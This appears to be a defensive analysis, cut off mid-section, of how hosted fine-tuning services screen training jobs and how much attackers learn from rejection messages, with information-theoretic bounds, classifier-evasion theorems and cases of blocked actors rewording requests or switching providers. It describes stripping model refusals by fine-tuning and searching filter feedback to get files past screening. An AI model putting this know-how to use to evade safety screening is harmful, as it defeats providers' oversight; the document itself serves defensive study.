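# What attackers learn from rejected fine-tuning jobs, and what each attempt costs them

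## What does a hosted fine-tuning service check, and what does it say when it rejects a job?

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model that already works. A company such as OpenAI first trains a large language model on a large amount of text. A customer then supplies a much smaller set of examples, and a short round of training shifts the model's behaviour towards them. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) lists better performance on a particular task, new skills and greater accuracy as the usual reasons to fine-tune. A customer could get some of the same effect by including instructions and examples in every request. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), so the customer can send shorter requests and train on far more examples than would fit in one request.

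The customer mainly supplies a training file. In the most common method, each line holds one conversation, including the reply the customer wants the model to give. The sample file in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* teaches a chatbot to answer factual questions correctly but sarcastically. OpenAI and Microsoft both require at least ten examples, and OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends starting with 50 good ones. OpenAI reported that by April 2024, thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since the company opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023.

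Fine-tuning is "hosted" when it runs on the provider's machines and the provider never hands over the weights. Microsoft, for instance, reserves a model fine-tuned on its serverless service for the customer who trained it, but the customer cannot download it. Keeping the model makes screening worthwhile, because the provider can inspect the training file, test the fine-tuned model and switch it off later. If the customer could download the model, the provider could still inspect the file but would lose the ability to test the downloaded copy or switch it off.

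Fine-tuning can be misused because refusals are learned behaviour. Developers train their models to decline requests for, say, malware, and more training can undo that. In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM used ten training examples to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. The resulting model complied with a wide range of harmful requests. The model and the price are now out of date, but the result explains why providers screen fine-tuning jobs. The underlying paper, *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, also shows that honest customers can weaken a model's refusals by accident, so a provider that finds a damaged model can't conclude that the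 customer was an attacker.

An attacker who wants a model without refusals could also download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and retrain it without anyone monitoring the process. Using a hosted service is worth the trouble only if the hosted model is better at the attacker's intended task.

### One job, from upload to release

In this report, a job means one submission of a training file, together with the training run and the checks that follow. A customer's log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows the order of events. The customer created a job to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini at 15:31:07. Seven seconds later, OpenAI's system had validated the files and queued the job. Training started three seconds after that and took about 47 minutes. At 16:18:34 the log records a new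 fine-tuned model and, in the same second, the start of an evaluation against OpenAI's usage policies. The evaluation hit an internal error and restarted twice over the next 41 minutes, and then the job failed, although nobody had judged the customer's data harmful. The finished model therefore existed before its safety test began, and a job can fail at the last stage, after the provider has done all the training.

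A job can stop at several points, the first of which is access, because the customer needs an account with permission to fine-tune. Microsoft's Foundry platform also lets customers split permissions so that one employee can train a model but only another can deploy it. This protects companies from their own staff but doesn't stop an attacker who owns the account.

The next checks are on the uploaded file's format. Microsoft's service confirms that the file uses the right format and text encoding and is smaller than 512 MB. A customer learns nothing about the safety filter from a format failure, provided they can tell it apart from a safety failure. The image cases below show that they sometimes can't.

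Data screening checks the file's content before training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how this works on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. While importing the data, the service looks for harmful content involving violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, or self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft fixes the severity thresholds, and even customers with permission to loosen the content filters on a deployed model cannot loosen them. OpenAI screens files too, since customers receive its rejections, but its fine-tuning guide does not describe the screening.

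Training then takes minutes to hours. The customer can watch how closely the model fits the data, but this doesn't directly measure safety. After each epoch (one full pass through the file), the service saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model at that point, and both providers keep the last three. Without further checks, a customer could stop a job early and take a partly trained model that nobody had tested. Microsoft prevents this by providing a deployable checkpoint from a paused job only after the safety evaluations are complete.

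Then comes post-training evaluation, in which the provider tests the model's behaviour, whatever the file looked like. OpenAI assesses the model in 13 categories:

- advice that violates its policies
- threatening harassment
- hate
- threatening hate
- sensitive data
- highly sensitive data
- help with illicit acts
- propaganda
- instructions for self-harm
- expressions of intent to self-harm
- sexual content
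- sexual content involving minors
- violence

Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many of the evaluated examples in any category fail. The guide doesn't include the thresholds, the number of test examples, or an explanation of what separates "sensitive" from "highly sensitive" data.

Azure's version simulates a conversation with the new model and measures how often the model returns harmful content, using the same four categories as Azure's data screening. Microsoft does not publish the test prompts, but a Microsoft note describes the evaluation tool it offers for customers' own applications. In that tool, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned for the purpose attacks the application, and a second GPT-4o model labels the risk in each answer from very low to high. The check on fine-tuned models draws on Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics, so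 it probably works similarly, though Microsoft doesn't say the two are the same.

A model that passes goes to the customer, and the provider can still monitor its use. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists moderation during use as the third standard defence, after checks on the file and on the finished model. OpenAI describes one such process for requests to GPT-5, rather than for fine-tuning jobs. It sorts requests by risk and emails a warning to any organization that repeatedly exceeds a high threshold. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off access. An attacker caught at this stage has already had some use of the model, so they have lost less than one whose job failed at data screening.

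### What the customer learns from a rejection

A rejection is the provider's decision to stop a fine-tuning job or withhold the resulting model. ("Refusal" here means a model declining a request.) How much the customer learns from a rejection varies considerably by provider and by the stage at which it happens.

OpenAI's data screening reveals the least. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another forum thread, a customer copied out the rejection notice. The stated reason was "an unsafe training file" that contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or that attempts to create model outputs that violate them. The notice doesn't specify which of these two faults applies, and it gives no category, line number or count. The customer had already run the data through OpenAI's public moderation model, a classifier for harmful text, at a very strict setting, and it had flagged nothing.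 The same file had also been accepted for GPT-3.5. By this customer's account, a file that passes the public classifier can still fail the private one, and the outcome can depend on the base model.

OpenAI's error messages were deliberately vague at first, at least for fine-tuning on images. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a customer posting as wguo6358 could not understand why OpenAI kept rejecting photographs of industrial settings. The error did not distinguish between a policy violation, an inaccessible link and an oversized image. Someone who appears to work for OpenAI replied that the company had kept its messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse" and was now making them more specific. OpenAI would start to give reasons, but would not identify the skipped examples unless they were bad enough to block the whole file.

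In the same thread, though, this person looked up the customer's file and posted twelve row numbers to inspect. The customer worked out that some of the pictures contained human faces, which OpenAI did not allow. So a helpful employee can reveal far more than the automatic message does, and a provider worried about leaks has to consider what its support staff say as well as its error text.

OpenAI gives much more detail after training. Its message lists the categories in which the model missed the threshold, and the job's event record has further details. The guide recommends using this information to narrow down which categories to target in retraining, and an attacker can follow that advice as easily as an honest customer can. The same dataset can also pass once and fail later. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained on a dataset that had passed before,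 with the same settings and random seed, and the model failed. A reply attributed this to a problem that OpenAI had since corrected, and suggested waiting a day or two before trying again. A customer who sees a pass turn into a failure therefore cannot be sure that anything in the file caused it.

Azure identifies the type of harm at both stages. Microsoft's sample message for data screening lists hate and unfairness, self-harm and violence, and includes a request to fix the data and try again. Real rejections have sometimes contained more than the sample. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (RAI stands for responsible AI), quotes one that lists violence with the number 70 beside it, apparently a count of offending lines, and then a heading for the line numbers with nothing under it. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation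 API didn't*, shows the same empty heading and complains that the service does not show which rows are at fault. Because the heading is empty in both posts, the line numbers were probably missing from the service's output rather than lost in copying, though two posts are limited evidence.

Cohen had also tried to clean the data with OpenAI's public moderation model, and Azure rejected the cleaned file for the same reason. That rejection may not mean the two filters differ, because Cohen's script sets a strict threshold but never applies it, and it tests each message without the rest of the conversation.

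The most detailed rejection involved image files. Hassan K (2025), in *Training file*, quotes an Azure notice that gives a separate count for each fault: 889 files that were not images, 35 oversized images, 131 with captchas, 6 with faces and 1 with people. It also gives the limit of 200 skipped examples. The three content-related counts total 138, which is under that limit. If the limit treats every skipped example alike, the job failed mainly over file formats, but the customer still learned how the content filter had judged the images.

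| Provider and stage | Message | Level of detail | What the customer can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, data screening | The training file is unsafe | Verdict only, with two possible causes | Guess at the cause, change the file and resubmit, or ask support |
| OpenAI, post-training evaluation | The model missed the threshold in certain categories | Names of the failed categories, out of 13, with results in the event record | Change the data that bears on those categories and retrain |
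| Azure, data screening of text | The data failed for certain harm types | Names of the harm types, out of four; in Ayala's case also a count | Look for lines of that type, edit them and resubmit |
| Azure, validation of image files | Too many skipped examples | In Hassan K's case a count for each reason, and the limit | Replace enough images to get under the limit |
| Azure, post-training evaluation | The model cannot be deployed because it scored above acceptable thresholds | Names of the harm types, out of four | Review the data and resubmit |

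None of these messages includes a score. Only the one about the image limit shows a customer how far a job was from passing, and the rest show at most the direction in which it went wrong.

The customer posts are good evidence of how providers word their rejections, because customers pasted in the text. They can't reliably show how often the filters err, since customers whose jobs go through have no reason to post. In the image thread alone, estimates of wrongly flagged examples range from roughly 100 in 22,000 to nearly 80% of one customer's images, though that customer's images turned out to contain faces.

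Azure's messages may also have changed since the documented samples, which date from 2025. OpenSkillIndex's *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic*, an April 2026 index of Microsoft's documentation, still includes the safety-evaluation page, but under the older "classic" version of the platform. Microsoft's May 2026 guide confirms that a checkpoint from a paused job must still pass safety evaluations before it can be used. For data screening, the best recent lead is SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a third-party copy from June 2026 of what looks like Microsoft's own helper file for developers. It quotes an Azure error, "User data has failed data safety check", which doesn't name a harm type. If that is now the standard text, Azure has moved closer to OpenAI's practice at this stage. However, the same file directs customers to a separate Azure classifier that can identify suspect rows,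 so customers would not necessarily have less information even if the error message is terser.

### Which services are open in 2026

OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, and from January 2027 existing customers won't be able to create jobs either. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning, including for OpenAI's models. Its May 2026 guide lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, says current customers can keep training those two models for longer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the strongest OpenAI model on the list. By the end of May 2026 Microsoft described it as "gated GA", meaning it is generally available but customers need approval to train it. They can train it only by reinforcement fine-tuning, in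 which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training favours the ones that score well.

The list also includes four open-weight models, among them Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. An attacker gains almost nothing by getting a harmful file past the screening for these models, because anyone can download them and train them privately. Microsoft's page on safety evaluation covers only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so it is unclear whether the open-weight models go through the same checks.

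Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab, whose service is called Tinker, also sell fine-tuning. The messages above come from OpenAI and Microsoft, so they don't show what the other three companies check or how they word a rejection.

### The attacker

The attacker in the following sections is a customer, or someone who passes for one. They write the training file and can put anything in it. They also choose the base model and the training settings, such as the number of epochs. Like any customer, they see whether the job went through, at which stage it stopped, and the text of the message. They do not see the filter's scores, the test prompts or the model's weights. If a job passes, they can use the resulting model to find out whether it still refuses harmful requests.

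After a rejection, an attacker can change the file and submit it again from the same account or, after a ban, from another account that they have opened, bought or stolen. A probe is a job submitted at least partly to learn how the filter decides. Providers cannot assume that a job submitted after a rejection is a probe, because honest customers also edit and resubmit their files. Cohen did so after a failure, as Azure tells customers to do in its error message.

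*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* considers an adversary who is harder to stop, whose dataset looks completely innocuous and whose finished model behaves well under evaluation until a trigger known only to the adversary appears. Someone who already has such a technique may never receive a rejection, and has little to learn from one. Limits on repeated attempts matter most against attackers who still have to find a working method by trial and error.

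## How much can an attacker learn from one rejection?

An attacker who works by trial and error relies on what each verdict rules out. Information theory measures the information in a verdict in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers can distinguish four possibilities and three can distinguish eight, so a message with k possible values carries at most log₂(k) bits.

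Here k is the number of outcomes the customer can tell apart, however long the message is. OpenAI's data-screening notice lists two possible causes for a rejection, but its wording is always the same, so the customer learns only whether the file passed, which is at most one bit. After training, OpenAI names the categories that failed. There are 13 categories, and each can pass or fail, so there are 8,192 possible results, or at most 13 bits. A count can provide nearly as much information. The notice that Ayala quoted had the number 70 beside "violence". For a file of 1,000 lines, that number could have been anything from 0 to 1,000, which is at most about 10 bits.

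| What the customer sees, for a file of 1,000 records | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which of Azure's four harm types failed | 16 | 4 bits |
| How many records the filter flagged | 1,001 | about 10 bits |
| Which of OpenAI's 13 categories failed | 8,192 | 13 bits |
| Exactly which records the filter flagged | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |

### Why most verdicts carry less than the maximum

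A verdict carries less than its maximum when the customer could have predicted it. If a job fails with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail verdict carries 1 bit of information on average when both outcomes are equally likely, and less as the result becomes more certain. Providers don't publish failure rates, but suppose 95% of an attacker's jobs fail. Each verdict then carries about 0.29 bits on average, and ten together carry less than 3. A rejection carries only 0.07 bits, because the attacker expected it, while a pass carries 4.3. But only one job in twenty passes, and an attacker whose job passes every check has the model and may no longer need the information.

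The 0.29 also depends on which jobs the attacker submits. An attacker who submits files they expect to pass about half the time gets close to a full bit from each. To design such files, they need some idea of which files the filter accepts and which it rejects, which they lack at the start.

The 13 category verdicts fall short of 13 bits for the same reason. If each category failed 5% of the time, independently of the rest, the 13 verdicts together would carry about 3.7 bits. But they aren't independent. OpenAI defines threatening hate as hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm, so a model that fails on threatening hate will probably fail on hate too. The attacker can also predict much of the result from the file. Someone who trains a model to help with burglary already expects it to fail on illicit acts and pass on sexual content. OpenAI produces these verdicts only for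 jobs that pass data screening, so an attacker whose file is rejected before training learns nothing about how the finished model would have scored.

### Finding one flagged record among 1,000

Suppose an honest customer has 1,000 records, and the filter wrongly flags one of them. The filter rejects any file containing that record, and the customer sees only a pass or a fail, so each job reveals at most one bit. Identifying one record among 1,000 takes about 9.97 bits (log₂ 1,000), so no method can guarantee finding it in fewer than ten jobs.

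Ten jobs are also enough to find the flagged record. The customer submits half of the records. If the job fails, the flagged record is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other half. The customer then splits the half that contains it, and after ten rounds one record is left. To meet OpenAI's minimum of ten examples per file, the customer can fill up the last few files with records that have already passed.

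*Group Testing* (2019), a survey of the mathematics of finding defective items by testing them in batches, gives a general rule called the counting bound. Each yes-or-no test reveals at most one bit, so finding the defective items takes at least log₂(N) tests, where N is the number of possible sets of defective items. If five of 1,000 records are flagged, there are about 8.25 trillion possible sets, so the customer needs at least 43 verdicts to identify them.

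A more detailed message shortens the search considerably. If the first rejection identifies the line, the customer needs no further verdicts. A line number under the heading that Ayala and Cohen both found empty could therefore have replaced ten jobs. Naming only the type of harm helps less. If the message names violence and 50 of the 1,000 records involve violence, the customer has to search only those 50, which takes six verdicts.

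Real customers don't always search efficiently. In *Fine tuning is almost impossible*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer had received a rejection notice that didn't identify any line. The customer was putting ten copies of each record into a separate file and uploading the files one by one. For 1,000 records, that could take 1,000 uploads, while repeatedly halving the dataset takes ten.

An attacker may have to use something closer to the slow method. Halving works because the customer can test 500 records at once. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 ideas for disguising a harmful file, exactly one of which would get through, and failures give no hint about the untried ideas. Each job tests one idea. The first verdict provides about 0.01 bits, and the attacker needs about 500 jobs on average, despite starting with the same ten bits of uncertainty as the honest customer. The counting bound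 is therefore a minimum, and an attacker reaches it only if each job can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. If failures do give hints, the attacker will need fewer than 500 jobs on average, and how many fewer depends on how similar the ideas are to one another.

### When the filter rejects only "too many" bad examples

The count of ten verdicts is based on the assumption that one flagged record is enough to get a file rejected. But according to the notice in *Fine-tuning blocked*, the file was rejected because it contained "too many examples" that violate the usage policies. OpenAI doesn't publish the threshold.

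Halving can fail completely under such a rule. If the limit is ten flagged records and a file has twelve, the file is rejected. But if the customer splits it in two and six flagged records land in each half, both halves pass. These results seem contradictory to a customer who takes a pass to mean that a file is clean. A file with only one flagged record would also pass, so the customer would never learn about that record. If the limit is a share of the file instead of a fixed number, the result also depends on how many unflagged records the file contains, and deleting some of them can turn a pass into a rejection.

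Each verdict still gives at most one bit, so the counting bound still holds, but the customer needs a different method to approach it. Mathematicians call this problem threshold group testing, in which a test is positive only if the batch contains at least a certain number of defective items. Research on it is still active, and *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (2026) cites two other papers on the subject from June 2026. Some of this work allows for a gap, a range of counts in which the test can come out either way.

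Testing one record at a time is slow but works better here, because a file with ten copies of one record is either entirely flagged or entirely clean. Other customers delete records until the file passes. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one customer cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it. All 105 deleted lines may have been a problem, but with a "too many" rule and no line numbers, the customer couldn't tell which could have stayed. Azure's notice for image files avoids this difficulty by printing both the counts and the limit.

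### Noisy verdicts

So far, the same file has always received the same verdict. With noise, it sometimes gets a different one. Noise is different from a false positive. If a filter rejects the same harmless file every time, it is wrong about the file, but the attacker still learns exactly what the filter does, which is what they want to know.

If each verdict has a random 10% chance of being wrong, it carries at most 1 − H(0.1) bits, or about 0.53. The customer looking for one record among 1,000 then needs at least 19 verdicts instead of ten. Plain halving also becomes unreliable, because one wrong verdict sends the search into the wrong half, and all ten verdicts are right only 35% of the time.

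Submitting each file several times reduces this error if the errors are independent. A customer who submits each file three times and takes the majority result cuts the error rate per step from 10% to 2.8%, and five submissions cut it to below 0.9%. With five submissions in each of ten rounds, the search takes 50 jobs and finds the right record about 92% of the time. Noise at this level therefore multiplies the number of jobs by about five but doesn't stop the search. If the error instead comes from something fixed, such as a filter that gives an identical file an identical score, the customer learns no more from 50 submissions of that file than from one.

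Fine-tuning services have several plausible sources of noise. Training involves random choices, which a customer can limit by fixing the random seed, and the finished model's answers can vary from one test to the next. Technical faults are another source. In the thread that wguo6358 started, another customer explained that OpenAI's system downloads each image when it checks the file, so a slow or interrupted download could look like a policy violation.

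*Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* describes a nearly controlled test. A customer ran two jobs side by side on identical data, changing only the label on the message that gives the model its standing instructions, which was "system" in one file and "developer" in the other. One job finished, and OpenAI blocked the other for containing too many violations. Either the verdict was noisy or the label affected it, and a single pair of jobs can't show which. Running a few more jobs with each label would have separated the two explanations.

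### Changing verdicts

Filters also change over time, and repeating a submission doesn't help with that. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, the same dataset passed once and failed later. Random variation or a stricter test could have caused the change. But if the reply was right to blame a fault at OpenAI, the rejection carried no information about the dataset, and a customer who rewrote the data in response would have done so needlessly. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a second customer likewise complained that the same dataset was blocked a month later.

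When the filter changes, earlier verdicts become less useful to an attacker. Ten bits of information about last month's filter may amount to only three about this month's, and the attacker can't easily tell how much still applies. Averaging old and new verdicts makes the problem worse because it mixes results from two different filters. The attacker can only check by resubmitting some old files, which uses up jobs and reveals nothing new if the results still hold. These threads are a handful of complaints, so they show that verdicts sometimes flip but not how often.

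### From bits to numbers of attempts

If each answer carries less information, an attacker should need more attempts. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tested this in *Bits Leaked per Query*, using prompt-based attacks on seven language models. The attacks tried to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions, answer harmful requests, or reproduce text it had been trained to forget. When the attacker saw only the model's answers, success took about a thousand queries. It took about a hundred when the attacker also saw the probabilities the model had assigned to each word, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's written reasoning.

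Doubling the information per answer roughly halved the number of queries for attacks that adjusted each query based on earlier answers. Attacks that only reworded the request each time gained almost nothing. A detailed rejection message therefore helps only attackers who use it to adjust their next attempt.

Their general formula needs some care. Kaneko and Baldwin state that an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε) / I queries, where I is the number of bits per answer. This can't be true of every secret. If the secret is a single yes or no and one answer reveals it outright, one query is enough, but for a failure rate of one in a thousand the formula demands ten. Their version for a secret with K possible values rests on a standard inequality and doesn't have this problem:

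number of queries ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂(K) − 1) / I

With 1,000 possible values, a failure rate of 1% and one bit per answer, this gives nine queries, one fewer than the ten that halving takes. With 0.29 bits per answer, it gives 31 queries.

### What the theorems on evading classifiers prove

The counting bound applies to someone who wants to identify a particular thing, such as a flagged record. An attacker usually wants any file that passes and still does most of the intended harm. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) formalizes this problem, with spam as the main example. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can send it any other message to see whether it counts as spam. They also have an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and every change to it makes it less valuable to them. The goal is to find a message that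 passes while losing close to as little of that value as possible, using a number of queries that grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the problem.

Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can find a low-cost message that gets past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each feature of a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as they like. If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word is present, determining whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. The attacker can still find a passing message that costs at most twice the minimum, provided that every change costs the same. An attacker can therefore get past a filter while ignorant of much of how it works.

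Other filters can't be searched efficiently. Lowd and Meek describe one that lets exactly two messages through. An attacker who starts with the worse of the two can find the better one only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search, because the filter's answers give no clue to what it is. The attacker with 1,000 unrelated ideas faces a small version of this problem.

Lowd and Meek also ran their method against two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on how many words the attacker was willing to try, and the worst case took almost 6.5 million. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguised message needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker found no word that changed the verdict, so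 the search could not begin. They had designed the method to be easy to analyse and thought an attacker who knew the field would need far fewer queries.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to every filter whose blocked set or accepted set is convex, which includes linear filters. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as with a ball but not a ring.

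Let D be the number of features, and let L be the number of halving steps needed to estimate the size of the smallest change that gets past the filter, to the accuracy the attacker wants. When the blocked set is convex and the size of a change is the sum of the changes to each feature, the method needs on the order of L + √L × D queries. No method can guarantee success with fewer than D or L queries, whichever is larger. For example, if there are 1,000 features and the attacker knows the smallest size only to within a factor of 1,000 but wants to get within 10% of it, L is 7. The proof by Nelson and colleagues guarantees success with about 14,000 queries. The attacker needs at least 1,000 in the worst case, because fewer would leave at least one direction unexplored, and a smaller change that gets past the filter may lie in that direction.

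When the accepted set is convex instead, the method still works, but the number of queries grows with roughly the fifth power of D. How the attacker measures distance matters even more. If the attacker uses straight-line distance and the blocked set is convex, every method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Getting within a factor of two of the minimum distance then takes at least 1.3 million queries with 100 features and more than 10⁶² with 1,000.

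### Why the theorems don't transfer to training files

These proofs assume that the attacker knows which features the filter measures and can submit any combination of them. A customer who writes a training file doesn't know the features or how the text maps onto them. *Classifier Evasion*, a position paper on the open problems by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, points out that this mapping is already difficult with email. Several emails can have the same features, and some combinations of features don't correspond to any email a person could write. With post-training evaluation, the provider tests the model rather than the file, so the attacker would also have to predict how a change in the file changes the model.

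There is also no reason to expect the sets of accepted and rejected files to be convex. A file "halfway between" two accepted files may not even be a meaningful idea. The position paper notes that efficient evasion looks impossible in general when the accepted set is made up of separate pieces, unless the attacker can exploit some structure in the filter. That would favour the provider, but the theorems are about the worst case, and a particular attacker may know more or be lucky.

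The notion of cost doesn't carry over well either. A spammer can read an edited message and judge how much the edits weakened the sales pitch. Someone who edits a training file wants a model that is still useful for the harmful task. A job can pass and still produce a model that is useless for that task, and the attacker can find this out only by trying the model, not from the pass-or-fail verdict.

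The theorems also assume that the filter never changes and always gives the same answer to the same query, and the forum reports show that customers can't count on either. Some researchers have proposed deliberately adding randomness to filters as a defence. According to *Classifier Evasion*, this seems to make evasion harder, but whether it provably increases the number of queries an attacker needs was an open question in 2010. Attackers can average out independent noise by repeating each query, which suggests that such noise would increase the number of queries by a constant factor.

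Other assumptions understate what an attacker can learn. The theorems assume that the attacker sees only yes or no, but a real rejection message may contain more. Nelson and colleagues observe that if a linear filter reveals its score, an attacker can reconstruct the filter completely with D + 1 queries. For the filter with 1,000 features, that means 1,001 queries instead of up to 14,000. No rejection message from OpenAI or Azure includes a score, but a count such as Ayala's might serve as a rough substitute, because an edit can lower it from 70 to 60 without changing the verdict.

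An attacker could also build or borrow a copy of the filter and experiment on it without submitting any jobs. The closer the copy, the fewer verdicts they need from the real filter. OpenAI's public moderation model, an obvious candidate, appears to be a poor copy of the private filter. The customer in *Fine tuning is almost impossible* reported that the public model gave scores of 0.000064 to records that the private filter rejected.

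The theorems count queries but don't account for the time or money each one takes. A spammer can realistically send a few thousand test emails, and the UK AI Security Institute's one-bit result concerns prompts, which an attacker can also send in bulk. A verdict on a finished model that took 47 minutes to train is no more informative because of that time.

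## Does withholding the reason for a rejection help?

There seems to be no public case of an attacker caught probing the filter of a hosted fine-tuning service. The large AI companies regularly report misuse they have stopped, but these cases are of other kinds. OpenAI (2025) had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024 for abuses such as scams, cyberattacks and covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers similar abuses, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam network. Google (2026) has often seen private companies try to extract the abilities of its models, which it calls a form of corporate espionage. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who told Google's Gemini a false story to get help finding security flaws.

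Microsoft's closest case is its December 2024 lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to the complaint, the group used stolen customer keys to generate images on Azure's OpenAI service, and its software helped users work out how to get around the content filter. However, that filter applied to prompts and images rather than training files.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody probes these filters. Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. A provider may also miss probing because honest customers edit and resubmit rejected files too. But attackers may be leaving these services alone because open-weight models are less trouble.

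### What blocked attackers did next

Several attackers in Anthropic's report learned from being blocked, although they were using its chat model, Claude, and not a fine-tuning service. In the clearest case, another AI lab wanted to train its own model on the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, which Anthropic tries to prevent. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the techniques that worked in a much larger campaign.

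This lab behaved like the attacker with 1,000 unrelated ideas. It needed to know only which requests had worked, not why the others had failed, so withholding the reasons would have made little difference. But the method depends on each attempt being quick. Running 12,000 fine-tuning jobs one after another would take about 13 months if each trained for 47 minutes, as in the forum customer's log.

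In two other cases, the attacker did use the reason Claude gave. A Russian-speaking operator at a radio station in the Central African Republic had Claude score employees' articles, partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. The operator of an election-manipulation service in Malaysia asked for help with a fabricated dossier, which Claude identified as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated more innocent wording for the same work. Anthropic doesn't compare these cases with unexplained refusals, so it's unclear how much longer the operators would have needed without the explanation.

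Others switched to another provider. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and moved to models whose safeguards its employees thought were weaker. The developer of a platform for life scientists, some of whom were working on dangerous viruses, set it up to send a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. A rejection is enough to prompt an attacker to switch, even without a reason. Withholding the reason can slow down attackers who keep adjusting their attempts, but it can't stop them from finding out that another provider is easier to get past.

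### Malware writers and private scanners

Malware writers have been testing against filters for much longer. They want to know before an attack whether antivirus software will detect their program. Public scanning websites may share uploaded files with antivirus companies, so a criminal market developed for scanners that promise to keep files private.

AVCheck, one of these services, let customers check whether various antivirus tools could detect their malware, until police took it offline in May 2025 (CyberScoop, 2025). Dutch police told The Record that it was among the largest services of its kind used by criminals internationally. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas announced the seizure of four domains and a server (*Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, 2025). Investigators had made undercover purchases and linked the services to known ransomware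 groups. The group behind the services also sold "crypting", which disguises malware from antivirus programs, so a customer could disguise a file, scan it, and disguise it again if the scan found anything.

An earlier service, Scan4You, shows how valuable such testing can be to attackers. According to the Justice Department, one customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers, and one retailer spent about $292 million as a result. A US court sentenced one of Scan4You's operators to 14 years in prison in 2018.

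Attackers have since used AI to automate the cycle. Anthropic describes a group whose activity is consistent with the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If the malware had been detected, the agents modified and rebuilt it until it was undetected, then prepared it for use.

These attackers needed only the name of each product that raised an alarm, not the reason, because they could run another test almost immediately and at little cost. An attacker who could test training files as cheaply would also need only the verdict on each file.

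But fine-tuning filters are harder to test in secret than antivirus software. Antivirus companies sell their products, so a scanning service can install dozens of them and run tests that the companies never see. The filter on a hosted fine-tuning service stays on the provider's machines, so every test is a job submitted to the defender from an account the defender can inspect. Nobody can run a service like AVCheck for fine-tuning filters unless someone leaks the filter or builds a good copy. Malware is also ready to use once it passes, whereas an attacker whose training file passes must wait for the training to finish, and the finished model must pass too.

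### Card thieves and decline codes

Card thieves have to test stolen cards against a system their opponents control. A thief with a list of stolen card numbers doesn't know which still work, so they try small payments at an online shop. The bank that issued the card sees each attempt and returns a code to the shop. Some codes help the thief. For example, "insufficient funds" means that the card works but the account doesn't have enough money, so the thief may try a smaller amount or wait until payday. "Incorrect security code" shows which detail the thief still needs.

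When a card is declined, the payments industry gives some people more detail than others. Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, gives the shop the specific decline code. If the code shows that the card has been reported lost or stolen, Stripe tells the shop to give the customer only a generic decline. An honest cardholder can still call the bank, prove their identity and ask what happened.

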